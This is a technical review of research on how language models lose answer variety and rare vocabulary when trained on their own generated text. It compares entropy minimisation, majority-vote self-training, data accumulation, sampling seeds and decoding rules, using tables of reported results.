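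*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of training a model to concentrate on its probable answers. One fine-tunes the model to lower the entropy of its next-token distributions on text it has written. The other uses reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. With Qwen-7B, the reinforcement-learning version matched or beat standard methods that used 60,000 labelled examples. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* groups answers by meaning before measuring entropy, so different wordings of one answer do not count as uncertainty. Its method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

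*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps. So little training could hardly teach a model much mathematics, which supports the claim that these methods draw out abilities it already has. The paper also reports that the training amplifies high-probability tokens.

### One try against many

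The last two columns of the table above illustrate the main objection. Accuracy on one try rises from 37.5% to 48% after four rounds, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries falls from nearly 100% to 78%. Researchers call these measures pass@1 and pass@16, where pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern even when the reward came from an outside check of correctness. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tests, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points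 ahead at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so the team read the model's solutions to some of the hardest problems. The original model had correctly answered 25 very hard school maths problems at least once, and it had produced a valid solution to 24 of them. The team also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts, so less random output does not fully explain the loss.

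Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison for training without labels in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the MATH-500 questions. The semantic-entropy method in the table groups answers by meaning.

| Model | MATH, one try (%) | MATH, 16 tries (%) | AIME 2024, one try (%) | AIME 2024, 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
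| Original | 67.4 | 89.6 | 10.0 | 32.4 |
| Majority vote | 79.3 | 83.2 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.9 | 88.9 | 11.8 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote with novelty reward | 79.8 | 93.8 | 19.0 | 43.2 |

After majority-vote training on the AIME 2024 questions, the model scored 16.7% on them whether it had one try or 16. Extra tries no longer helped, as the theory predicts for a model that has settled on one answer per question.

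The team also found that, among MATH-500 questions on which the majority was wrong, the share with at least one correct minority answer fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105 of majority-vote training. This made a wrong majority harder to overturn.

This loss does not always occur. An 8-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained by majority vote on MATH-500 kept or slightly improved its scores with 16 tries on MATH and two AIME sets. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their original versions at up to 16 tries after reinforcement learning. That test does not rule out the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, in which the original model overtakes the trained one, because it often appeared only after more tries.

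### When one-try accuracy also collapses

Continued training can also destroy the one-try gain. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems, using an automatic code grader to assign rewards. One-try accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. This was a single run, but shorter chained runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The grader checked the code itself, so a wrong majority vote cannot explain the collapse. Lin attributes it to excessive optimisation, which narrowed the model around fragile patterns that happened to earn rewards.

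He and colleagues found a similar pattern when the reward came from the model itself. They used five kinds of self-reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems, and all five eventually failed, in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, because a model can predict repeated tokens with great certainty. Majority voting deteriorated more slowly, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

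In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (October 2026) prove that the variety of a model's answers can shrink even when training doesn't favor particular answers. They study iterative self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly samples its own answers and takes a small training step on all of them. Because the samples come from the current model, the expected change in its parameters is zero. Its expected entropy still falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates, because random steps in opposite directions then lower entropy on average.

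Suppose a model chooses between two words and its only parameter is the probability of the first, now 0.9. An update moves it to 0.95 or 0.85 with equal chance. Entropy starts at 0.47 bits and becomes either 0.29 or 0.61, an average of 0.45. A single update can therefore increase variety, even though updates reduce it on average. This is the same drift that removes words by chance when sampling at T = 1, but here it is derived for gradual parameter updates. The result requires entropy to be concave in the parameters, which it need not be in a neural network, especially where the model is already very certain.

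### What defenders reply

Early stopping is the most direct remedy. In Lin's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model ended ten short stages of training with an average accuracy of 11.8%. When Lin kept the best checkpoint from each stage and shortened the next stage to match, the average was 22.2% over three runs. Early stopping was less reliable with a newer training algorithm, and one of three runs collapsed in its final stage. The developer also still needs some questions with known answers to tell when accuracy peaks, because with majority voting the reward keeps rising after accuracy begins to fall.

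Another remedy is to train on very few questions. He et al. saw no collapse in 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, whereas training on 512 or more consistently failed. Even training on 32 problems for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong did not cause collapse, and scores on other tests improved. This is probably because training on a small set changes the model's general behaviour much less. These results support adapting a model to a small set of current questions, but not repeated training on a large corpus.

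Developers can also reward variety. Zhou and colleagues kept the majority vote but gave more credit to solutions whose reasoning differed from the others, and added two settings that discourage early narrowing. Their row in the table shows that this improved both one-try and 16-try accuracy, so the two measures do not have to conflict.

Many tasks have one correct answer, and users want it on the first try. If a student asks for the original price of the shirt, a model that gives the correct answer, £100, only once in 16 attempts is little help. On such tasks, most of the varied answers that sharpening removes are wrong.

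### Why these gains do not settle the vocabulary question

These benchmarks score a final number, a chosen option or a working program, so a model could lose many uncommon words without scoring lower. Results on specialist questions are also hard to interpret. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Zuo and colleagues found that one-try accuracy rose in five of the six models in their main comparison and fell from 29.1% to 27.7% in the sixth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Zhou and colleagues' test, majority-vote training on MATH-500 cut the share of GPQA questions that the 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least once in 16 tries from 85.6% to 75.9%. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 99% on this measure. The fall shows that the model varied its choices less, but it may not have lost any knowledge.

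The methods also treat wording differently, so two of them could reach the same accuracy but produce models with very different vocabularies. Under He and colleagues' idealised majority-vote training, all the probability ends up on texts that reach the majority answer, but the relative probabilities of those texts do not change. If 2% of them use a certain rare word before training, 2% still do afterwards. Huang, Yan and colleagues point out that random training errors can disturb these proportions. Training on the single most probable text does not preserve them even in theory.

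Open-ended writing also lacks a final answer that a program can easily count to take a majority vote. If a user asks for possible causes of a long-lasting cough, infection, asthma and sarcoidosis can all be correct. Concentrating on the most probable response could remove sarcoidosis from the model's answers even though it is a valid possibility.

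## The case that the damage comes from discarding human data or from faulty pipelines

Many of the experiments that made model collapse well known used full replacement. Supporters of the third view regard this as unrealistic, because a company that has collected human text still has it when it trains its next model, and most old web pages stay online. They therefore attribute much of the reported damage to the design of the experiments. They also attribute some of it to faults in the software that generated the text.

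### Replacing data and accumulating it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two practices. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. In one series, the team replaced the old dataset with the new one, and in the other, they added the new one to all the earlier data. They then trained a new model from scratch on the result.

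The first model, which had 9 million parameters, had a loss of 1.82 on test stories, a perplexity of about 6. When each new dataset replaced the last, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth, a perplexity of about 18. When the data accumulated, the fourth model's loss was 1.74. Dataset size does not explain the whole difference, because the loss still rose to 2.18 when the team replaced the data but generated enough text each round to match the size of the accumulated set. The models trained on accumulated data also trained for more steps, which may be why their loss fell slightly.

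The team also generated text at a sampling temperature of 0.3. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model, a perplexity of about 19,000. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the loss was 1.75 at the fourth model. Keeping the original data can therefore offset a strong bias towards probable wording, at least over three rounds of generated text and as measured by average prediction loss. The team did not test greedy decoding. TinyStories is also a poor test for specialist vocabulary, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories for kindergarten-age readers.

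Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. A linear model fits noisy data, generates new data with fresh noise, and a second model fits those. If E is the expected error of the first model, the expected error of the nth is

- E × n when each dataset replaces the last,
- E × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) when it replaces the last but grows to match the accumulated size,
- E × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) when the data accumulate.

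After 100 rounds these come to 100, 5.2 and 1.63 times E. When the data accumulate, round i adds a dataset that makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted parameters by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum of the 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for maximum-likelihood fitting, the principle behind the usual training loss. Under standard assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that the number of samples per round grows slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even though all the data is kept.

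### Larger models and limited computing power

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 12,500 examples from a dataset of instructions and answers. Test loss again rose when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when it was added to the earlier data.

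To limit compute, the team also tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. Test loss rose faster than with full accumulation and more slowly than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

This compromise protects rare words less well. Suppose a term occurs ten times in a million tokens of human text, and the developer adds nine million generated tokens that never contain it. A random sample of one million tokens from the combined ten million will include the term once on average and miss it about 35% of the time.

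Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of human examples or their share of the mixture matters more, and found that both had an effect in the 2-billion-parameter model. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding roughly a thousand generated ones lowered the test loss. With more human examples than that, generated text almost always raised the loss, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the human data did. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulation can add so much generated text that the final model is worse than one trained on human text alone. In these papers, "avoiding collapse" means that the error stays within bounds, which still allows some lasting harm.

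### The dispute over definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues show that some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

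Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that Shumailov and colleagues' OPT-125m experiment shows collapse. By their reading, the perplexity of later models levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first, rather than growing without limit. They accept that collapse occurred only in the sense that later models wrote text the first would never have produced. They also argue that the results do not show a vanishing tail, but this is hard to judge because the experiment did not track whether particular words survived.

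Their argument about time is stronger against the fear of total collapse than against the fear of losing rare words. In the model of chance loss described earlier, the expected time until only one word is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of this collapse. But a word that occurs only once or twice can disappear within a few rounds, as the earlier table of survival times shows. Schaeffer and colleagues expect average loss to stay under control and some of the real tail to disappear, though they cannot estimate how much.

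They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any measure of collapse other than average loss. This is a serious gap in the case for accumulation, because average loss can hide damage to rare words.

### How much human text rare words need

Le's November 2026 experiments address this gap by counting rare words. The main experiments use a word-trigram model, which chooses each word mostly from counts of which words followed the previous two. It is far weaker than a neural network, but a researcher can see exactly which words it contains.

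Le trained the first model on 30,000 tokens from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later model on a corpus of the same size that mixed text sampled from the previous model at T = 1 with fresh sentences from the book. Rare words are those outside the book's 1,000 most frequent. The table gives averages over five runs at generation 12, with coverage measured relative to the first corpus.

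| Human text in each generation | Rare-word coverage | Coverage from the fresh text alone | Perplexity, relative to generation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | none | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| All past data kept | 1.00 | not applicable | 1.3 |

The same experiment on *Moby-Dick* gave coverage within 0.02 of these figures. The 1.00 in the last row is guaranteed, because Le counts words in data that still includes the original corpus. Perplexity on human text nevertheless rose by 30%, so the model became worse at predicting Darwin even though its data had lost no words.

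Fresh text does more than its own coverage suggests. With 10% fresh text, the new sentences contain only 15% of the rare words, yet the corpus holds 49%, because the models also pass on words from the human text of earlier rounds. Le describes the process with a recursion:

qₜ₊₁ = φ + (1 − φ) σ qₜ

Here qₜ is the share of rare words present in generation t, and φ is the chance that the fresh text contains a given rare word. A word missing from the fresh text (probability 1 − φ) can still come from the generated text if it was present in the previous generation (probability qₜ) and the model reproduced it (probability σ). The share settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ), which is 0.75 when φ = 0.40 and σ = 0.78. With no fresh text, φ is zero and every rare word eventually disappears unless the model always reproduces it.

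A single value of σ does not fit real words, because a word with twenty copies in the corpus nearly always survives a round, while a word with one copy often does not. If σ were 0.78 for every word, coverage without fresh text would fall to 0.05 by generation 12, but the measured figure is 0.20. Le therefore made the predictions with a drift calculation, which draws words at random according to their counts in the previous corpus and then adds real human sentences. No part of the calculation was fitted to the results, yet its predictions were within 0.03 of the measured coverage in every generation on both books. The trigram models therefore lost rare words almost entirely through random sampling.

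A small neural network that writes one character at a time showed the same benefit from human text, but it started from a much lower level than a model that picks whole words because it misspelled most rare words in the first generation. After six generations, its corpora kept 4% of their rare words without fresh human text and 41% with 30% fresh text.

### Pretrained weights as a reserve

Le ran the same test on OPT-125m, fine-tuning the original pretrained model in every generation on 4,000 blocks of text from WikiText-2. Without fresh text, coverage at generation 10 was 0.59, well above the drift prediction of 0.33. It was 0.69 with 10% fresh text, 0.81 with 30% and 0.89 with 50%.

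The likely reason is that the pretrained weights, which came from a much larger collection of text, restored words that an earlier corpus had dropped. In the drift calculation, only fresh text can restore them. The timing fits this explanation. The first generated corpus kept slightly fewer rare words than the calculation predicted (0.75 against 0.78), and the advantage appeared only in later generations, once there were missing words to restore. With 30% or 50% fresh text, the calculation was accurate to within 0.04, probably because human sentences were already restoring most of the missing words.

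Le's comparison of restarting and inheriting models on scientific abstracts also supports the explanation. The restarting models' disadvantage on rare words levelled off, but the inheriting models' disadvantage was still growing after ten generations.

A developer who restarts each model from the same pretrained weights has not discarded human data entirely, even if every new training text comes from a model, because those weights retain information learned from human text. Experiments that restart this way understate the loss that would occur if each model started from the previous model's weights. The pretrained weights also cannot restore information that appeared after pretraining, such as the name of a newly described disease.

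### Repeated random numbers

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one kind of rapid collapse to a software setting. They used vLLM, a program for running language models on many prompts at once. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number from an exponential distribution for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and outputs the token with the highest result. With this method, each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability.

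A seed is a starting value that makes random numbers repeatable. If a developer gives a whole batch of prompts one seed, vLLM uses the same random numbers for every prompt in the batch. If the developer keeps that seed for the next generation, vLLM uses those numbers again.

Suppose many prompts give "sarcoidosis" a probability p at a certain position, and its random number there is x. Averaged over the numbers of the other tokens, its chance of winning is

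w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

With p = 0.05 and x = 0.02, w is 0.68, so a word that should appear in 5% of the answers appears in about 68%. If training moves the model halfway towards this corpus, p rises to 0.37, and with the same x in the next generation, the word appears in 97% of the answers. An x of 0.2 in the first generation would instead have cut the word's share from 5% to about 2%. If x changes from prompt to prompt or from one generation to the next, these gains and losses cancel out on average.

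To test this, Liu and Han had models continue short passages from Wikipedia. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 continuations in each generation and measured what share of the four-word sequences in the output were distinct. That share was at least 98% at the start. The table shows the share after three generations for two models, with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Same random numbers for every prompt | Same random numbers in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B (%) | StableLM-3B (%) |
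|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| Yes | No | 95.5 | 98.1 |
| No | Yes | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| No | No | 99.9 | 100 |

Removing either condition prevented the rapid loss. With both conditions in place, seven models from five families fell to between 4.5% and 38%, but all seven stayed at 98% or above with independent random numbers. Using new shared numbers in each generation was not completely safe, because in two of three longer runs a single phrase had spread to 15% and 30% of the texts by generation 8. Liu and Han therefore recommend a separate seed for each prompt.

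Chance determined which phrases took over. In one series, the dominant phrase was a string of capitalised words that appeared in none of the prompts. The training also made the damage last. When Liu and Han gave the third-generation model of that series a separate seed for each prompt, the phrase still appeared in 46% of its texts.

The same fault affects some of the evidence for accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues' published script sends 64 identical empty prompts to vLLM under one seed. Liu and Han ran this kind of request with a stand-in model and got 64 copies of every text. In the data Kazdan and colleagues released for one round of the 27-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Some of the damage they attribute to discarding old data may therefore come from duplicates, though Liu and Han did not measure how much.

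The fault cannot account for model collapse in general. Greedy decoding and standard beam search use no random numbers, so the fault does not explain the original OPT-125m results. At T = 0.7, repeating the random numbers made little difference. Even with independent numbers, the share of distinct sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 99.1% to 91.6% over six generations. The first view predicts this slower decline at low temperatures. Three of the eight models in the main tests became incoherent with independent numbers, though their texts remained different from one another. Most of these results come from a single run per setting.

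### The limits of keeping human text

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continuing to use real human data as the standard remedy for collapse. The remedy works better against greedy decoding if new human text keeps arriving. In the earlier example, where a common term has probability 0.6 and a rare term 0.4, greedy decoding always writes the common term. For a learner that reproduces its corpus exactly, the table gives the rare term's probability when the generated corpus replaces the old data, when the developer adds equal amounts of generated text to the original data, and when 30% of each new corpus is fresh human text.

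| Rounds of generated text | Replace | Accumulate | 30% fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Accumulation protects the term better at first, but the term's share keeps shrinking as generated text is added to a fixed amount of human text. Regularly adding human text keeps the share above a minimum. The continued decline under accumulation agrees with Marchi and colleagues' proof that a model sampled at low temperature eventually collapses even if its developers keep all the data. It is also consistent with the good results at T = 0.3 above, which cover only three rounds.

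Coverage is also weak evidence of comprehension, since a model may learn almost nothing from a single occurrence of a word. In Le's test with invented facts, the restarting models scored 19%, while models trained wholly on human text scored 55%. A concept's absence from a model's output can also overstate how much the model has lost. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data for a model that generates faces, its new faces rarely had glasses any more, but it could still reproduce the glasses in a photograph it was given.

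Some specialist subjects may have little human text to add. A rare disease, for example, might have only a few hundred case reports. Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest that generated text is most useful in such cases, since it lowered average loss only when human examples were scarce. But these subjects also have the fewest human uses of a specialist term to keep a model from losing it.

A field whose vocabulary changes needs more fresh text than a stable one. Le tested this by moving a window through the two books, so that new words entered and old ones left. With a fixed window, about 30% fresh text was enough to keep 80% of the coverage of a wholly human corpus. When the whole window changed every generation, the requirement rose to about 45%.

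The supply of human text may depend on the models. Le points out that people who can ask a model may stop finding things out for themselves, and may then write down what the model told them. If finding something out takes effort worth 30% of the value of a correct answer, Le's mathematical model predicts that people will keep switching to asking until the language model's answers are right only 70% of the time, when the two options are equally worthwhile. This result assumes that research takes everyone the same effort, and Le has not tested it on real users.

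## Whether the decoding rule decides how far vocabulary narrows

Adding human text can restore rare words to a training corpus, but the decoding rule affects how many are lost. Greedy decoding and beam search narrow generated text most. Sampling usually narrows it less, but a small model can still lose most of the distinct words in its output over nine rounds if sampling uses a temperature slightly below 1 or excludes a small part of the tail.

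### Searching for the most probable text

Aboulalaâ points out that greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole text. The invented probability tree below shows every two-word completion a model might give for "Her doctor diagnosed".

| First word | Second word | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| chronic (0.6) | bronchitis (0.40) | 0.24 |
| chronic (0.6) | infection (0.35) | 0.21 |
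| chronic (0.6) | inflammation (0.25) | 0.15 |
| pulmonary (0.4) | sarcoidosis (0.70) | 0.28 |
| pulmonary (0.4) | fibrosis (0.30) | 0.12 |

Greedy decoding picks "chronic" (0.6) over "pulmonary" (0.4) and then adds "bronchitis", which gives a text with probability 0.24. A beam search that keeps two partial texts still has "pulmonary" after the first step. It extends both and returns the more probable result, "pulmonary sarcoidosis", with probability 0.28. In this case, beam search writes a specialist term that greedy decoding misses.

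If "fibrosis" instead followed "pulmonary" 70% of the time and "sarcoidosis" 30%, beam search would return "pulmonary fibrosis". Keeping more partial texts would not change this, because a wider beam only makes the search more likely to find the most probable text. Sampling at T = 1 would still write "sarcoidosis" in 12% of texts. Beam search therefore helps a rare term only when the term is part of a high-probability sequence, so it is a limited remedy for lost vocabulary.

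*A Good Sample is Hard to Find* (Kedzie and McKeown, 2019) describes a small neural network that could write a name that a search for probable text did not find. The network turned lists of facts about restaurants into sentences. In its training data, the name "Burger King" appeared only in requests that listed eight facts. When Kedzie and McKeown listed three facts and asked for a sentence about a place near a Burger King, even a beam of 512 partial texts did not produce the name. Adding random noise to the network's internal state during greedy decoding produced more than 10,000 sentences that contained it.

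Highly probable text also tends to repeat itself. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue web pages, and counted how many texts ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This happened in 74% of texts from greedy decoding and 29% of texts from beam search with a width of 16, compared with 0.3% of human texts. They found that each repetition of a phrase made the model more likely to repeat it again. Wider beams mostly produced shorter texts, and the number of distinct three-word sequences stayed very low at every width. On one prompt, a beam width of 64 or more produced no text at all, because the model gave an empty continuation the highest probability.

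Human text is much less predictable than greedy or beam-search text, with a perplexity of 12.4 under the same model, compared with about 1.5. Text sampled at T = 1 was less predictable than human text, with a perplexity of 22.7, and contained slightly more rare words. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable tail of the model's distribution, where tens of thousands of improbable tokens together receive too much probability.

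### An early test in machine translation

Translation researchers compared decoding rules for generating training data before the term "model collapse" existed. To get more training data for an English-to-German translator, they often use back-translation, in which a German-to-English model translates German text written by people. The English output and the original German become extra training pairs. Developers usually generated the English with beam search.

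In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues (2018) added 24 million back-translated sentence pairs to 5.2 million human-translated ones. They scored the final translator with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The average score was 31.0 without back-translations, 31.8 with beam search, 32.0 with greedy decoding, 32.9 with top-k sampling (k = 10) and 33.5 with unrestricted sampling. The translator could fit the beam-search text almost perfectly after a few passes, so it had little more to learn from that text.

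Rare words are probably not the main reason for the gain. The team also damaged beam-search output by deleting some words, replacing others with a filler and slightly shuffling their order. This restored no rare vocabulary, yet the translator scored 33.4, almost as good as with sampling. More varied input may instead have made the translator more robust. With only 80,000 human pairs, beam search did better than sampling, probably because the weak model's samples contained too many errors.

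A follow-up, *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), traced some of those errors to label smoothing, a training technique that gives every word a little probability. Turning off label smoothing or excluding low-probability words from sampling worked better than unrestricted sampling.

These experiments cover one round, and the machine-written text served only as the translator's input. They are evidence that highly probable text can be poor training data, but they do not measure how a model's own vocabulary changes.

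### Six decoding rules over ten models

Drayson and colleagues compared six decoding rules in the loop described earlier, in which GPT-2 and SmolLM2 (about 120 million and 360 million parameters) continue Wikipedia passages. Generation 0 was trained only on human articles. They measured perplexity on human test articles. Their diversity score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences within a text, so 100 means no sequence occurs twice. The formula printed in the paper subtracts each share from one, but that formula cannot produce the reported scores. Human text scored 88.8. Each cell below gives the values for generations 0 and 9.

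| Decoding rule | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 → 82.7 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 13.4 → 90.2 | 7.0 → 3.0 |
| Beam search (5 texts) | 29.3 → 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 13.4 → 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 29.3 → 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 13.4 → 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
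| Top-k, k = 50 | 29.3 → 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 13.4 → 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 29.3 → 49.0 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 13.4 → 21.8 | 87.4 → 47.4 |

Greedy decoding and beam search worsened perplexity the most in both models. Most of the variety was already missing at generation 0, because the models generated repetitive text under these rules even when trained only on human writing.

After greedy training, GPT-2's most probable next token was correct 34.9% of the time, down from 38.7%. After training on samples at T = 1, it was correct only 32.5% of the time, although perplexity was much better than after greedy training. Accuracy depends only on the top-ranked token, whereas perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the token the human author used, whatever its rank. The greedy-trained model had apparently kept many of the same top-ranked tokens but given too little probability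 to the alternatives, which is the kind of damage the first view predicts.

Sampling at T = 1 barely changed SmolLM2, but it raised GPT-2's diversity above the human level and made its text incoherent. GPT-2's score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 90 to 7. High diversity alone therefore doesn't show that a model still writes well. GPT-2 may have assigned less reliable probabilities to unlikely words than SmolLM2 did, so that each round of training passed more errors to the next.

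Sampling at T = 0.9 gave GPT-2 the best final perplexity of the six rules, but much of the final text was repetitive. Both can happen because perplexity is measured on predictions that follow human-written words, while diversity is measured on 256 tokens that the model writes in a row. Each of those tokens becomes context for the next, so a little repetition can lead to more, as Holtzman and colleagues observed. Lowering the temperature slightly also suppresses the improbable errors that hurt GPT-2 at T = 1, without excluding any word.

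The bias still builds up over the rounds. For the idealised learner described earlier, nine rounds at T = 0.9 are equivalent to one round at about T = 0.39, whereas top-k sampling removes words only in the first round. This is consistent with top-k sampling retaining more diversity. For SmolLM2, T = 0.9 was the worst of the four sampling rules on both measures.

The diversity score counts repeated phrases, not rare words, so a model could score well while writing only common vocabulary. Restarting from the pretrained weights and having the model continue human-written passages also kept this loop relatively mild.

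In further experiments, Drayson and colleagues kept human articles in the training data but did not label them. They trained a detector of machine-written text and sampled more often from passages it rated as human. With equal amounts of human and generated text, this lowered GPT-2's final perplexity at T = 1 by 26% compared with training on all the data. For SmolLM2 at T = 0.9, perplexity fell by 1.5%, although diversity rose by 11%. Developers can therefore offset some of a decoding rule's effects by selecting the training data.

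### Counting rare words and common words separately

Those experiments measured diversity on text generated with the decoding rule under test, so a low score could mean that training had changed the model or only that the rule produces repetitive text. To separate the two, Srivastava had versions of GPT-2 generate their training text under different decoding settings for nine rounds, with each round starting from the previous round's weights. All the versions then generated test samples under one shared setting, T = 1 with top-p = 0.95. All the prompts came from five English literary works.

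Srivastava measured the variety of words with a family of entropies:

H_α = log₂(Σ p(w)^α) / (1 − α)

Here p(w) is a word's share of the text, and a larger α gives common words more weight. At α = 0 the formula gives the logarithm of the number of word types, so every type counts equally. At α = 2 it gives collision entropy, the negative logarithm of the collision probability defined earlier. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches min-entropy, which depends only on the most common word's share. A rise in any of these entropies means more variety by that measure.

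The measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a text has five word types, with shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and a later text has four types with 25% each. The later text has fewer types, but the largest share falls from 50% to 25%.

The table gives the change from generation 0 to generation 9, averaged over five runs, in samples of about 48,000 to 70,000 words. The last column shows the factor by which perplexity rose on a Jane Austen novel that was not in the training data.

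| Training setting | Word types | Collision entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 | −0.59 | × 11.6 |
| T = 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 | −0.23 | × 7.8 |
| T = 1 | −43% | +0.94 | +0.93 | × 3.8 |
| T = 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | +4.16 | × 8.1 |
| T = 1.25 | +172% | +6.62 | +6.66 | × 45.0 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.8 | −95% | −1.22 | −0.43 | × 22.4 |

At T = 0.7, the number of distinct words fell by 95% and the most common word's share of the text grew by about half. Supporters of the first view expect this pattern, which also appeared at T = 0.9, a setting many developers would consider mild.

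At T = 1 the number of types also fell, but common words became less frequent. "The" fell from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%. The ten most common words, all function words such as articles and prepositions, accounted for the whole fall in collision probability. When Srivastava left out the 50 most common words, every entropy measure fell. The greater evenness therefore came only from a few grammatical words, while the rest of the vocabulary shrank and became more concentrated.

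The measured loss also depends on sample length, which is why the 43% in the table is larger than the 24% given earlier for 13,000 words. In samples of 1,000 words or fewer, the later models used more word types than the original, probably because fewer repetitions of "the" left room for other words. Vocabulary can therefore appear to have grown in a short sample even though rare words have disappeared from a longer one.

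Losing word types while common words become less dominant is not in itself a sign of damage. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human text had the same effect. The number of types fell by about a third, but perplexity on the held-out novel improved by 40%. Specialising in a few books narrows a model's vocabulary.

### The settings that favour frequent words

Srivastava interpolated between the tested temperatures to estimate where each measure switches from falling to rising. For GPT-2 without truncation, the switch comes at a temperature of about 0.93 for min-entropy and about 1.04 for the number of word types. Below roughly 0.93, text narrows toward frequent words. Between the two temperatures, word types disappear, but the most common word also becomes less frequent. Above 1.04, the number of types grows, but the model gets worse at predicting human text.

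The extra types are not necessarily useful words. When Srivastava trained a Chinese model at T = 1.5 with top-p = 0.95, Chinese characters fell from 84% of its output to 0.05%, and fragments of Latin-script text replaced them. Raising the temperature also cannot simply undo truncation. With top-p = 0.8 and a temperature of 1.25, GPT-2 produced 18% more word types than at the start, but perplexity was 14 times higher.

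No temperature is safe for every model. The number of distinct words fell while the most common word became less frequent at temperatures of about 0.98 to 1.05 for a German GPT-2, and 0.94 to 1.02 for OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-2, the range was 0.88 to 0.96 when Srivastava used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

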